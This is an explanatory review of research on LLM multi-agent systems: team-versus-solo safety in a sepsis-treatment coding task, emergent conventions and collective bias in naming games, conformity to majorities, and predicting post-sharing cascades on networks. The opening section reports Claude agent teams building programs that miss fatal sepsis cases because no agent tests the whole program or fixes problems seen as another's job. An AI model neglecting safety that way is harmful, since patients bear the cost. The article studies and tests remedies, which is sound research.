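In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The two goals are incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it made no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be

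(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent's choices with those of a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not contact one another.

The programs built by teams were less safe. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did, which is about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

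A second task, building a program to recommend news articles, gave a different ranking. The safety measure was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The team's disadvantage was 3 points with Mythos Preview, the smallest of any model, and 12 to 17 points with the others. Someone who had tested Mythos Preview only on the news task would have expected almost no gap in the sepsis task.

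Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another Claude model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. An agent programming one part may never run the whole program, and one that finds a problem may regard it as another agent's job.

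To estimate how much this matters, the researchers first calculated the single agent's average advantage across the five models, which was 0.241 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing. The advantage shrank to 0.039, so these behaviours account for

(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 = 84%

of it. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that read the records also knew each program's final results, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

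The experiment kept the models fixed but changed part of the specification, since a programmer on a team has a narrower role than an agent working alone. A careful reader of the roles might have guessed that nobody would check the complete program. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm. But all five models had the same roles, so nobody could have predicted from the roles alone that the gap would be 59 points for one model and 1 point for another.

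Several remedies didn't reliably work. Group chat helped somewhat with two models in the sepsis task. The gap did not close when agents reviewed one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, or when all eight programmers were told that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

Giving that responsibility to one programmer, with permission to change any file, worked well with three models in the sepsis task and less consistently with the other two. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for everyone. It returned the sepsis teams to the single agent's level of safety with every model, and brought the news teams within a few points of that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The document seems to have worked differently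 from the lead, since it did not increase testing but probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their remedy may not suit other kinds of failure. Naming a lead does not ensure that the lead has read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues let only a lead complete the group orders and bookings, Opus 5 teams honoured the special request in 47 per cent of the repeated runs, compared with 46 per cent without that restriction.

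## How memory and group size shape conventions among AI agents

The agents that Srinivasan, Paliskara and their colleagues studied had tools, roles and long tasks, so it is hard to trace a group's failure to individual choices. This is much easier in the naming game, a standard model of how a convention, such as a shared word for an object, forms when nobody is in charge.

### The naming game with LLM agents

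Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had LLM agents play the game in these steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of letters in random order, and a record of its own last five games.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
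5. The program adds the game to both agents' memories, and any game older than the last five drops out.

The instructions told each agent to collect as many points as it could in a 100-round game against a single "Player 2", although the partner kept changing. They didn't mention a population. An agent therefore had a reason to match its partner but no reason to want the whole group to agree.

In populations of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from, all the agents came to use the same letter. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached agreement by the fifteenth population round, when each agent had played about 30 games at most. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed about as quickly as populations of 24.

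### How memory turns neutral choices into a preference

In the LLM populations, some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters mean nothing. The original naming game, in which simulated players follow fixed rules instead of consulting an LLM, predicts that each letter will win equally often.

One possible reason is that each agent already prefers those letters. To check, Ashery and colleagues asked agents with empty memories to choose a letter, thousands of times for most models. When Llama 3 agents could pick from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and so did their groups. But when the only options were Q and M, all four models chose M between 48.7 and 50.8 per cent of the time, and none showed a bias in statistical tests.

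Groups of these apparently neutral agents settled on M in 40 out of 40 runs with Llama 3, 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is collective bias, a preference in the group's outcomes beyond what its members show at the start. The evidence for it is overwhelming for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

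The bias comes from how agents respond to what they remember. Ashery and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 over an agent's first three games:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| It played Q, its partner played M | 95.1% |
| It played M, its partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Both played Q | 0.3% |
| Both played M | 99.0% |
| It played Q against M, then M against Q | 54.9% |
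| It played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% |
| Both played Q, then it played Q against M | 93.6% |
| Both played M, then it played M against Q | 15.9% |

After one game, the agent nearly always keeps its letter if it matched its partner's, and switches to its partner's letter if it didn't. If the agent treated M and Q alike, its percentages for choosing M after two memories that are identical except that the letters are swapped would add up to 100. After one failure they add up to 95.6, which is a slight lean towards Q. Averaged over the four possible memories, the agent chooses M 48.7 per cent of the time, which is still statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

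The real difference appears after two failures in a row, when an agent has tried both letters and seen both fail. The two mirror-image percentages now add up to about 140. Whichever letter the agent tried first, it is more likely to choose M next. Across the eight most likely memories at this stage, it chooses M 56.3 per cent of the time.

That small lean is enough to tip the group toward M, because agents match more often on the letter that is already more common. If two such agents meet at random, they match on M in 32 per cent of games (0.563²) and on Q in 19 per cent (0.437²). An agent that has just matched on a letter almost always plays it again, so more agents play M in the next round, and M then produces even more matches.

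Testing agents with empty memories could not have revealed this. Testing them after one game would have been worse, because they then lean slightly towards Q, the letter that loses. The bias doesn't seem to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurements on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings of characters as names. It was neutral with no memory, but after one game it chose one of the strings 63 per cent of the time.

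### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a population had agreed on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always played the other letter. If there were too few committed agents, the rest kept to the old convention or the population stayed mixed. Above a certain number, the whole population switched. That number is a tipping point, a value at which a small change in conditions produces a large change in the group outcome.

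| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The letter that wins more often is usually harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 agents abandon Q even when no agent is committed to the other letter and every agent's memory contains only Q. The two letters are equally hard to overturn among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, which fits their weak collective bias. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was a committed minority of about 25 per cent.

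Comparisons between the models are rough. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three games, and their experiment had three runs, while the others had ten. For the other models, a minority had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

With three of the four models, a population that starts in agreement on either letter keeps using it if nobody disturbs the population. Two populations with the same model, instructions and size can therefore have opposite conventions. This is history dependence, as in the modelled flocks after a falcon attack, except that the past is stored in the agents' memories rather than their positions.

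*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) correctly objects that the study can't show where norms among LLMs come from, because the experimenters supplied the reward for matching. But agreement doesn't depend on the reward. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), groups of 24 GPT-4o agents played a naming game with three labels and no rewards, and still settled on one label.

### Following the majority without memory or reward

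De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the reward and the memory. Half the agents start with opinion "k" and half with opinion "z". The program picks one agent at a time and shows it a list of all the others, with a random name and current opinion for each. The prompt describes the others as friends, and the agent replies with the opinion it wants to support. The prompt doesn't mention majorities or agreement, or include the agent's own previous opinion.

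The researchers described the state of a group by its majority,

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

where N₊ agents hold one opinion, N₋ hold the other, and N is the total. An even split gives m = 0 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. They then measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at each value of m. This is a response function, the measured probability that an agent takes an action, given what it is shown about others. In groups of 50, nine of the ten models they tested approximately followed the same curve:

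P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(b × m)]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. Only the number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, differs between the nine models. If b is 0, the agent picks at random, and if b is very large, it always sides with the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception because it sometimes went against small majorities.

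Suppose 70 per cent of a group hold the first opinion, so m is 0.4. An agent with b = 0.9 chooses that opinion with probability ½ × (1 + tanh 0.36), or 67 per cent. This is less than 70 per cent, so the majority shrinks as agents update. With b = 1.5, the probability is ½ × (1 + tanh 0.6), or 77 per cent, and the majority grows.

#### When a majority lasts

To find where the growing or shrinking ends, De Marzo and colleagues used mean-field theory, a calculation of group behaviour that replaces each individual's exact surroundings with an average or a probability distribution. Here it is a natural choice, since every agent really does see the whole group. The majority changes on average at the rate

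tanh(b × m) − m

and stops changing when

m = tanh(b × m)

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. When m is small, tanh(b × m) is close to b × m, so a small majority grows if b is above 1 and fades if b is below 1.

With b = 0.9, putting m = 0.5 into the right-hand side gives 0.42, putting 0.42 in gives 0.36, and repeating this leads to zero, so no majority lasts. With b = 1.5, even m = 0.1 gives 0.15, then 0.22, and the values climb until they settle at about 0.86, which in a group of 100 is 93 agents against 7. The lasting majority grows steeply as b rises just above the tipping point at b = 1. At b = 1.05, it is already about 69 to 31.

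A group can have a lasting majority without being unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if b is above roughly ½ × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The reason is that even when everybody already agrees, each agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2b). The group therefore has about N × e^(−2b) dissenters, and this number falls below one when b exceeds ½ × ln N. With b = 1.5, only groups of up to about 20 agents reach full agreement quickly. A group of 50 needs a b of about 2.0, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. Below these values, unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the average wait for one grows exponentially with group size.

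### Why larger groups find it harder to agree

Larger groups have more trouble agreeing, for two reasons. The b that a group needs to reach agreement rises with its size, because more agents have more chances to dissent. For most models, the agents' actual b also falls as the group grows.

The second effect is possible because each agent in De Marzo's experiment reads a list of all the others, so the number of agents is effectively part of each agent's instructions. By contrast, a modelled starling follows six or seven neighbours and an agent in the naming game sees five past games, however large the group is.

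It is unclear why models conform less when the list is longer, but there is good evidence that miscounting is not the main cause. De Marzo and colleagues gave models similar lists of letters and asked which letter was more common. When the lists were nearly balanced, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84 per cent of the time with 51 letters and 80 per cent with 501. At 501 letters it did better than GPT-4 Turbo, which has a far stronger majority force. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the original prompt matters. The test shows only that a model can find the majority when asked to, so it doesn't explain why the model follows the majority less in a large group.

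*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported the resulting size limits in August 2026, when the study appeared in a journal. The limits were about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still coordinate in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits.

The evidence for the figure of 1,000 agents is weaker than it may seem. In the preprint, the time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents to agree comes from a single run, and the researchers inferred Claude's ability from its measured b, which was well above 3.5. The models are also old. If the trend with capability has continued, current models could agree in much larger groups, but these experiments don't test that.

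The curve also depends on the prompt and the options. When De Marzo and colleagues replaced "k" and "z" with "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. For Llama 3 70B, two of five wordings of the prompt gave a very different curve. So b describes a model with a particular prompt, pair of options and group size, and a value measured in one deployment may not hold in another.

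De Marzo told Öz that groups of individually aligned agents can become "collectively misaligned" through conformity alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. The experiment with "k" and "z" can't establish this claim, because neither answer was wrong. But it does show that agents may adopt an opinion only because others hold it, which would make the agreement of a thousand agents poor evidence that they are right.

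### Why larger populations are easier to predict in the naming game

Group size has a different effect when agents meet in pairs. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) returned to the naming game with four models and 11 pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "man" and "woman". Running an LLM for every choice in a population of thousands would be very expensive, so they first measured how one agent responds to every possible memory.

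A remembered game has four possible outcomes, because each of the two players chose one of two words. With up to five games in memory, the number of possible memories is

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

For each memory, Flint and colleagues recorded in a table the LLM's probability of choosing each word. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities. The table serves as a surrogate model, a small statistical model that imitates an LLM agent's decisions with little computation.

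Populations of 24 agents departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways. Some exaggerated an existing preference. Some developed a preference their members didn't start with, as when neutral GPT-4o agents came to favour "African" over "White". Others reversed a preference, as with Llama 3.1, where a single agent leans towards "straight" over "gay" but populations of six or more lean towards "gay". The original naming game with biased players can produce only the exaggeration. Initial preferences also don't predict which option a population will favour. All four models start with nearly the same tendency between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations favour "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favour "his".

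Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", meaning a mismatch between what agents prefer alone and what their group does, not a conflict with human values.

The larger the population, the more reliably one word won. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the results were:

| Population | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
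| 1,000 | 100% |

In a population of three, the first few choices are largely luck, and a word that gets ahead by chance quickly fills every agent's memory. In a population of 1,000, chance leads in different parts of the population cancel out before any word can take over, so a small bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. Larger simulated flocks were more changeable than small ones, so no general rule links a group's size to how predictable it is.

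The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A developer who tested ten GPT-4o agents a few times might see both "White" and "African" win and conclude that either could become the convention, although with 1,000 agents the result would be certain.

#### What the theory predicted

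For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with a mean-field equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + sum over i and j of x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents that have memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after playing an agent with memory j. The equation subtracts the agents that leave memory k and adds those that arrive at it. All the P values come from the table of measured choices.

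When all the agents agree on either word, the shares stop changing. The researchers calculated whether this agreement would survive a slight disturbance. If the disturbance dies out, the agreement is stable. In most cases, agreement was stable either for both words or only for the usual winner. When both are stable, the starting point determines which word wins. Every population starts with empty memories, so large populations all settle on the same word.

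The theory also accounts for populations that never agree. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", it predicts that agreement on either word will not last. Large simulated Llama populations did stay mixed on this pair.

The theory and the large simulations use the same table, so their agreement checks the mathematics but not whether the behaviour of real LLM agents matches the table. To test that, Flint and colleagues ran live LLM populations of various sizes in three combinations of model and word pair, and the outcomes closely matched the simulations. They also compared the table with the live choices of Phi-4 agents for 64 memories. For four of these memories, the choices differed significantly from the table at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. This is good evidence that the table describes real agents, although it covers only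 three of the 44 combinations in the study.

Tests of isolated agents with empty memories missed the collective bias completely, and sometimes pointed to the wrong word, because they left out the memories that agents acquire by playing. Flint and colleagues also measured one agent at a time, but with the right measurements and theory they recovered what the groups did. Reading the table isn't enough, because some memories are common and others almost never occur, depending on how the game unfolds. Someone has to run the simulation or solve the equations, much as Bedau's account of weak emergence would suggest.

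The measurements are also specific to this game. Flint and colleagues note that an agent's biases might differ in a richer conversation, though when they had agents give short reasons for their choices, one word still won more reliably as the population grew. Sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, may matter more. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) identifies it as a control on whether a simpler version of the game reaches consensus. Flint and colleagues found that their own results were not sensitive to temperature, so its importance seems to depend on the version of the game.

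In each of these populations, all the agents ran on the same model, and any agent could meet or see any other. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, count both De Marzo's and Flint's work as successful predictions of group behavior from single agents. But they question whether the same measurements would work where some agents have many more contacts than others.

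## Predicting the spread of a post from one agent's measured responses

On a social network, an agent sees only the accounts it follows, and some agents follow far more accounts than others. In November 2026, Baumann and Starnini tested whether measurements of single agents can still predict what such a group does. Their example was a political post that spreads as agents share it.

Researchers call a chain of copied decisions like this a cascade, and cascades have a reputation for being unpredictable. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) wrote that it is very hard to predict how a cascade will end, even for someone who understands the behavior of each part of the system well. He gave a 1996 power failure in the western United States as an example.

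### A thousand agents and four posts

Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mistral 7B*, 2023). The prompt gives each agent the role of a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It shows the agent a post, the number of accounts the agent follows and how many of them support the post. The agent then answers yes or no to whether it will reshare the post. The four posts, each a single sentence, called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police, and a right for everybody to own a gun.

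A cascade begins when a randomly chosen fraction of agents, the seeds, share the post. In each round, every agent gets the prompt if more of its contacts have shared the post than when it last decided. An agent that answers no may be prompted again later, but an agent that has shared can't undo it. The agents have no memory, so a decision depends only on the post and the two numbers in the prompt. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

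The networks differ in how many contacts the agents have. An agent's number of contacts is its degree.

| Network | How the links form | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | At random | 2 on average |
| Denser | At random | 5 on average, never above 18 |
| Hub | Each new agent links to three existing ones, more often to well-connected ones | About 6 on average, 3 to 5 for most agents, up to 155 for a few |

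Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades for each post and network at each of 12 starting fractions between 2 and 26 per cent (nine for the gun-rights post on the hub network). The result depended on both the post and the network. On the denser network, one post had to start with 5.9 per cent of the agents to reach at least half of them, while another needed 20.6 per cent, even though only the sentence in the post differed and the model, instructions and network were the same.

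### Measuring one agent

To predict these cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured a response function with two inputs:

f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares the post at a single exposure, when m of its k contacts have shared it

The researchers sent the model the same prompt as in the simulations 200 times for each combination of m and k, and counted the yes answers. This estimates each probability of a yes with a standard error of at most 0.035. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, they chose its answer by a random draw. The measurements covered every degree in the three networks and took about two million queries per post.

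Testing how agents respond to the fraction m/k alone would have taken far fewer measurements. Watts assumed that only the fraction matters, because the more signals somebody receives, the less each one counts. Some evidence from people supports this. *Local cascades induced global contagion* (Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2016) studied when Skype users first paid for the service. The fraction of a user's contacts who had paid before the user did appeared not to depend on how many contacts the user had.

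The Mistral agents behaved differently. Their probability of sharing a post varied even when the same fraction of their contacts, 20 per cent, had shared it. When an agent saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post, the probability was at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of its 100 contacts share one, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

The agents didn't respond to the number of sharers alone either, as the point at which sharing becomes more likely than not shows:

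| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | The same as a number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | About 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | About 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | About 12 to 18 |

An agent with 152 contacts needs to see two or three times as many sharers as an agent with 20, but those sharers are a much smaller fraction of its contacts. Baumann and Starnini consider this consistent with the earlier finding that agents follow majorities less strongly in larger groups. The similarity is loose, because in the formula of De Marzo and colleagues an agent is undecided when the group is evenly split, whatever the group's size. Here, the fraction of sharers at which an agent is undecided changes as its number of contacts grows.

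The content of a post affects sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, the agent shared it with a probability of 0.82. For the other three posts, the probability was between 0.02 and 0.23. Agents with many contacts responded similarly to all four posts.

### From one decision to repeated exposure

An agent may see the same post several times as more of its contacts share it. The theory therefore needs the probability that the agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so, which is higher than the probability f(m, k) that it shares at the latest exposure. To have not shared, it must have refused every time:

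F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent's chance of sharing a post is 0.1 when one contact has shared it, 0.2 when two have, and 0.4 when three have. (These values are invented.) The probability that it refuses all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43, so the chance that it has shared the post is 0.57.

This is the same as giving each agent a hidden threshold at the start. With the invented values, 10 per cent of agents share once one contact has shared, 18 per cent share only after two have, 29 per cent only after three, and the remaining 43 per cent never share. The order in which the contacts share does not affect the final result. If several contacts share in the same round, the agent still gets a separate chance to share at each count.

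Well-connected agents also have more chances to share a post because they see it more often. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of sharing at each exposure has a 64 per cent chance of having shared after 20 exposures (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### From agents to the whole network

Mean-field theory turns F into the final size of a cascade. Baumann and Starnini used a version that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007). Its central quantity is q, the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link ends up sharing the post. That agent is either a seed or somebody whose own contacts persuaded it:

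q = s + (1 − s) × sum over k of w_k × A(k, q)

Here s is the fraction of seeds, and w_k is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. Links lead to well-connected agents more often because those agents have more links. A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts, reached by a link, comes to share when each of its other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. It is the average of F(m, k) over the possible numbers of sharing contacts, weighted by their probabilities.

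The calculation leaves out one contact because a post travels outwards from the seeds. When an agent is deciding whether to share, the contact it would pass the post on to has not shared yet and so can't have influenced the decision, as Gleeson and Porter explain in *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (2017). In their test, a simpler theory that counted all k contacts gave the wrong cascade sizes, while the corrected theory matched the simulations closely.

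For a small example, suppose every agent has three contacts and responds with the invented probabilities above, and 10 per cent of agents are seeds. Setting q to 0.10 on the right-hand side gives

0.10 + 0.90 × (0.18 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.28) = 0.119

The 0.18 is the probability that exactly one of the two other contacts shares, and the 0.01 is the probability that both do. Putting 0.119 back in gives 0.122, and after a few more repetitions q settles at 0.123. Doing the calculation once more with all three contacts gives the final size, about 14 per cent of the agents, so the post barely spreads beyond its seeds.

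A tipping point occurs when the equation has more than one solution. The cascade grows from the seeds and stops at the lowest solution. Adding a few more seeds can make that solution disappear, and q then climbs to a much higher one.

### The gun-rights post on the sparse network

On the sparse network, a small cascade reaches agents who mostly have few contacts and have seen only one of them share. Its growth therefore depends on F(1, k), which for a single exposure is the same as f(1, k). An agent with k contacts can pass the post to k − 1 others, so a newly persuaded agent persuades, on average,

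sum over k of w_k × (k − 1) × F(1, k)

further agents. A total above 1 means that even a tiny seed can set off a large cascade, a condition that Watts first derived for agents with fixed thresholds.

In a random network with an average degree of 2, a link leads to an agent with two contacts 27 per cent of the time and to an agent with three contacts equally often. Agents with two contacts always shared the gun-rights post after one exposure, and agents with three did so with probability 0.82. Agents with two contacts add 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.27 to the total, and agents with three add 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.44. Agents with more contacts can pass the post to more others, but they add only about 0.08 because they rarely share it after one exposure.

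The total is 0.79, while the other posts range from 0.03 to 0.33. Because 0.79 is below 1, an isolated chain dies out after reaching about five agents (1 / (1 − 0.79) = 4.8). But with enough seeds, some chains meet, and agents see two or more of their contacts sharing. The theory predicts that the cascade jumps to 73 per cent of the network when seeds make up 1.6 per cent of it. The other posts have no such jump on this network and spread further as the number of seeds increases.

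Baumann and Starnini then repeated the prediction with a response function that ignores degree. They expressed the curve for each degree in the network as a function of the fraction of contacts who had shared, then averaged the curves. When a third of an agent's contacts have shared the gun-rights post, the averaged curve gives a probability of 0.45, but the true probability for an agent with three contacts is 0.82. The averaged response therefore fails to predict the large cascade and underestimates the final size by up to half of all the agents.

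A test of randomly chosen agents might have missed the cascade for the same reason. Agents with two or three contacts spread this post through the sparse network. They are unusually willing to share it, but averaging their responses with those of better-connected agents hides this.

### How close the predictions came

Baumann and Starnini checked the measured responses in two ways. They used them as a surrogate model, replacing each LLM decision with a random draw from f(m, k), and they put them into the mean-field theory. Both methods closely reproduced most of the cascades among the LLM agents. The published figures allow a rough comparison of the starting fractions at which a cascade reaches half the network:

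| Network and post | Mean-field theory | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, gun rights | 1.6% | About 3% |
| Denser, post that spreads most easily | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Denser, post that spreads least easily | 21.1% | 20.6% |
| Hub, post that spreads most easily | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Hub, post that spreads least easily | 13.3% | 14.7% |

The theory is least accurate for the gun-rights post on the sparse network, where it predicts a tipping point of 16 seeds but the LLM agents needed about 30. The theory assumes an infinitely large network, and Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near tipping points to their network being finite. With so few seeds, the spread depends heavily on where in the network they are.

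The researchers could therefore predict the group's behavior from single agents, provided they measured those agents in the context in which they would act. They could predict both whether a post would take off and how far it would spread. The same measurements also work for any other network whose degrees they cover, with no further queries to the model.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the agreement is less surprising than it may sound. Their agents see only the post and two numbers, and the measurements record all three, so nothing else can systematically affect a decision. It is therefore puzzling that the police post spread slightly earlier among the LLM agents than their measured responses implied, and that on both random networks its spread was closer to the prediction that ignored degree. The post about limiting migration deviated in the same direction, but less. Baumann and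 Starnini don't explain either deviation.

### What it costs to ignore degree

The averaged response causes no error when every agent has the same number of contacts, because there is only one curve to average. StarDisplay is close to this case because each modelled starling reacts to about 6.5 neighbours. Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts, then made the contacts more unequal by moving links towards well-connected agents while keeping the average at seven. According to the theory, the error grew from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30, depending on the post. An error of 0.17 means that the predicted final size is wrong by 17 per cent of all the agents, averaged over the starting fractions.

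On the hub network, the most unequal of the original three, the mean error was between 0.17 and 0.38. The averaged response made every post spread too easily. It predicted large cascades from seeds of 1 per cent or less, whereas the theory with the full measurements predicted them only from seeds of at least 4.4 to 13.3 per cent.

These figures overstate how much accuracy a careful forecaster would lose by ignoring degree, because the average counts each degree once, however many agents have it. On the hub network, degrees of 10 or more get 94 per cent of the weight although only 11 per cent of the agents have them, so the averaged agent behaves almost like a hub. Baumann and Starnini also tried weighting each degree by how often a link leads to it. This reduced the average error across all posts and networks from 0.14 to 0.076, and left errors of 0.04 to 0.15 on the hub network. No way of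 averaging removed the error, and the weighting made it worse in three of the twelve combinations of post and network.

Using a single large group, as earlier consensus studies did, worked even less well. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response they had measured at 155 contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts has shared the post, a forecaster can match either the fraction, treating the agent as if a third of 155 contacts had shared, or the number, treating it as if one of 155 had. Matching the fraction predicted a large cascade on every network, even from the smallest seed tested, 0.5 per cent, while matching the number predicted almost no spread beyond the seeds. The actual cascades fell between these two predictions.

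Some studies that ignore degree avoid this problem. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) applied responses from fully mixed groups to networks of naming-game players. The players see the results of their last five games but not how many contacts they have, so degree can't affect their answers directly.

#### Why the error can't be corrected afterwards

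A forecaster can't correct for ignoring degree by scaling every prediction down by the same proportion, because the error can go in either direction. The averaged response underestimated the spread of the gun-rights post on the sparse network and overestimated it on the other two. The size of the error is also hard to guess. On the denser network, the responses to three of the posts depended on degree to almost the same extent overall, but the errors were 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113. The error depends on whether the averaged response is wrong for the combinations of m and k that agents encounter as the post spreads.

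Errors grow most near a tipping point. If a small mistake about one link leads to G further mistakes of the same kind on average, and each of those leads to G more, the total effect is

1 + G + G² + … = 1 / (1 − G)

times the original mistake. With G at 0.5, the mistake doubles. At 0.95, it grows twentyfold. G approaches 1 at the tipping point, where this approximation breaks down.

For the post about limiting migration on the denser network, the theory puts the tipping point at about 10 per cent of agents when it uses the full measurements and about 6 per cent when it uses the averaged response. If the post starts with 8 per cent of agents, the averaged response predicts that it will take over most of the network, but its spread actually stays small. Forecasting whether a post will take off therefore requires the most precise measurements when the starting fraction is close to the tipping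 point.

### Other models, longer memories and unknown networks

All of this evidence comes from one small model and one prompt. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording the gun-rights post would change the unusually strong response to it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues measured nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that group outcomes varied with both the model and the topic. For example, when 90 per cent of a group of 50 agents started out favouring "biological sex classification" over "gender self-identification", groups running Gemma 3 27B nearly always kept that majority, while groups running Llama 3.1 8B moved away from it. Gemma groups that started evenly split moved to "gender self-identification".

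The wording of the social information may also matter. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that eight models conformed to a stated norm 80 to 88 per cent of the time on average, with no consistent difference between an order from executives and a remark that "a few people mentioned it casually". But the Mistral agents went from almost never sharing to almost always sharing as the number of sharers increased. A response function measured with exact counts may not apply to agents that are told only vaguely what others are doing.

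Because the agents answer only yes or no, a single probability can describe each decision. Agents on a real platform could also comment on a post, rewrite it or argue against it, and what they write would affect the agents who read it. Baumann and Starnini suggest refining the measurements step by step for more complicated agents, for instance with a separate response function for each persona, until the predictions match.

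Memory would invalidate the formula for repeated exposure, which holds only if each decision is independent of earlier ones. If the agent with chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 remembered and always repeated its first decision, its chance of sharing the post within three exposures would be 0.10 instead of 0.57. Memory could also let small errors in the predicted decisions build up over many rounds.

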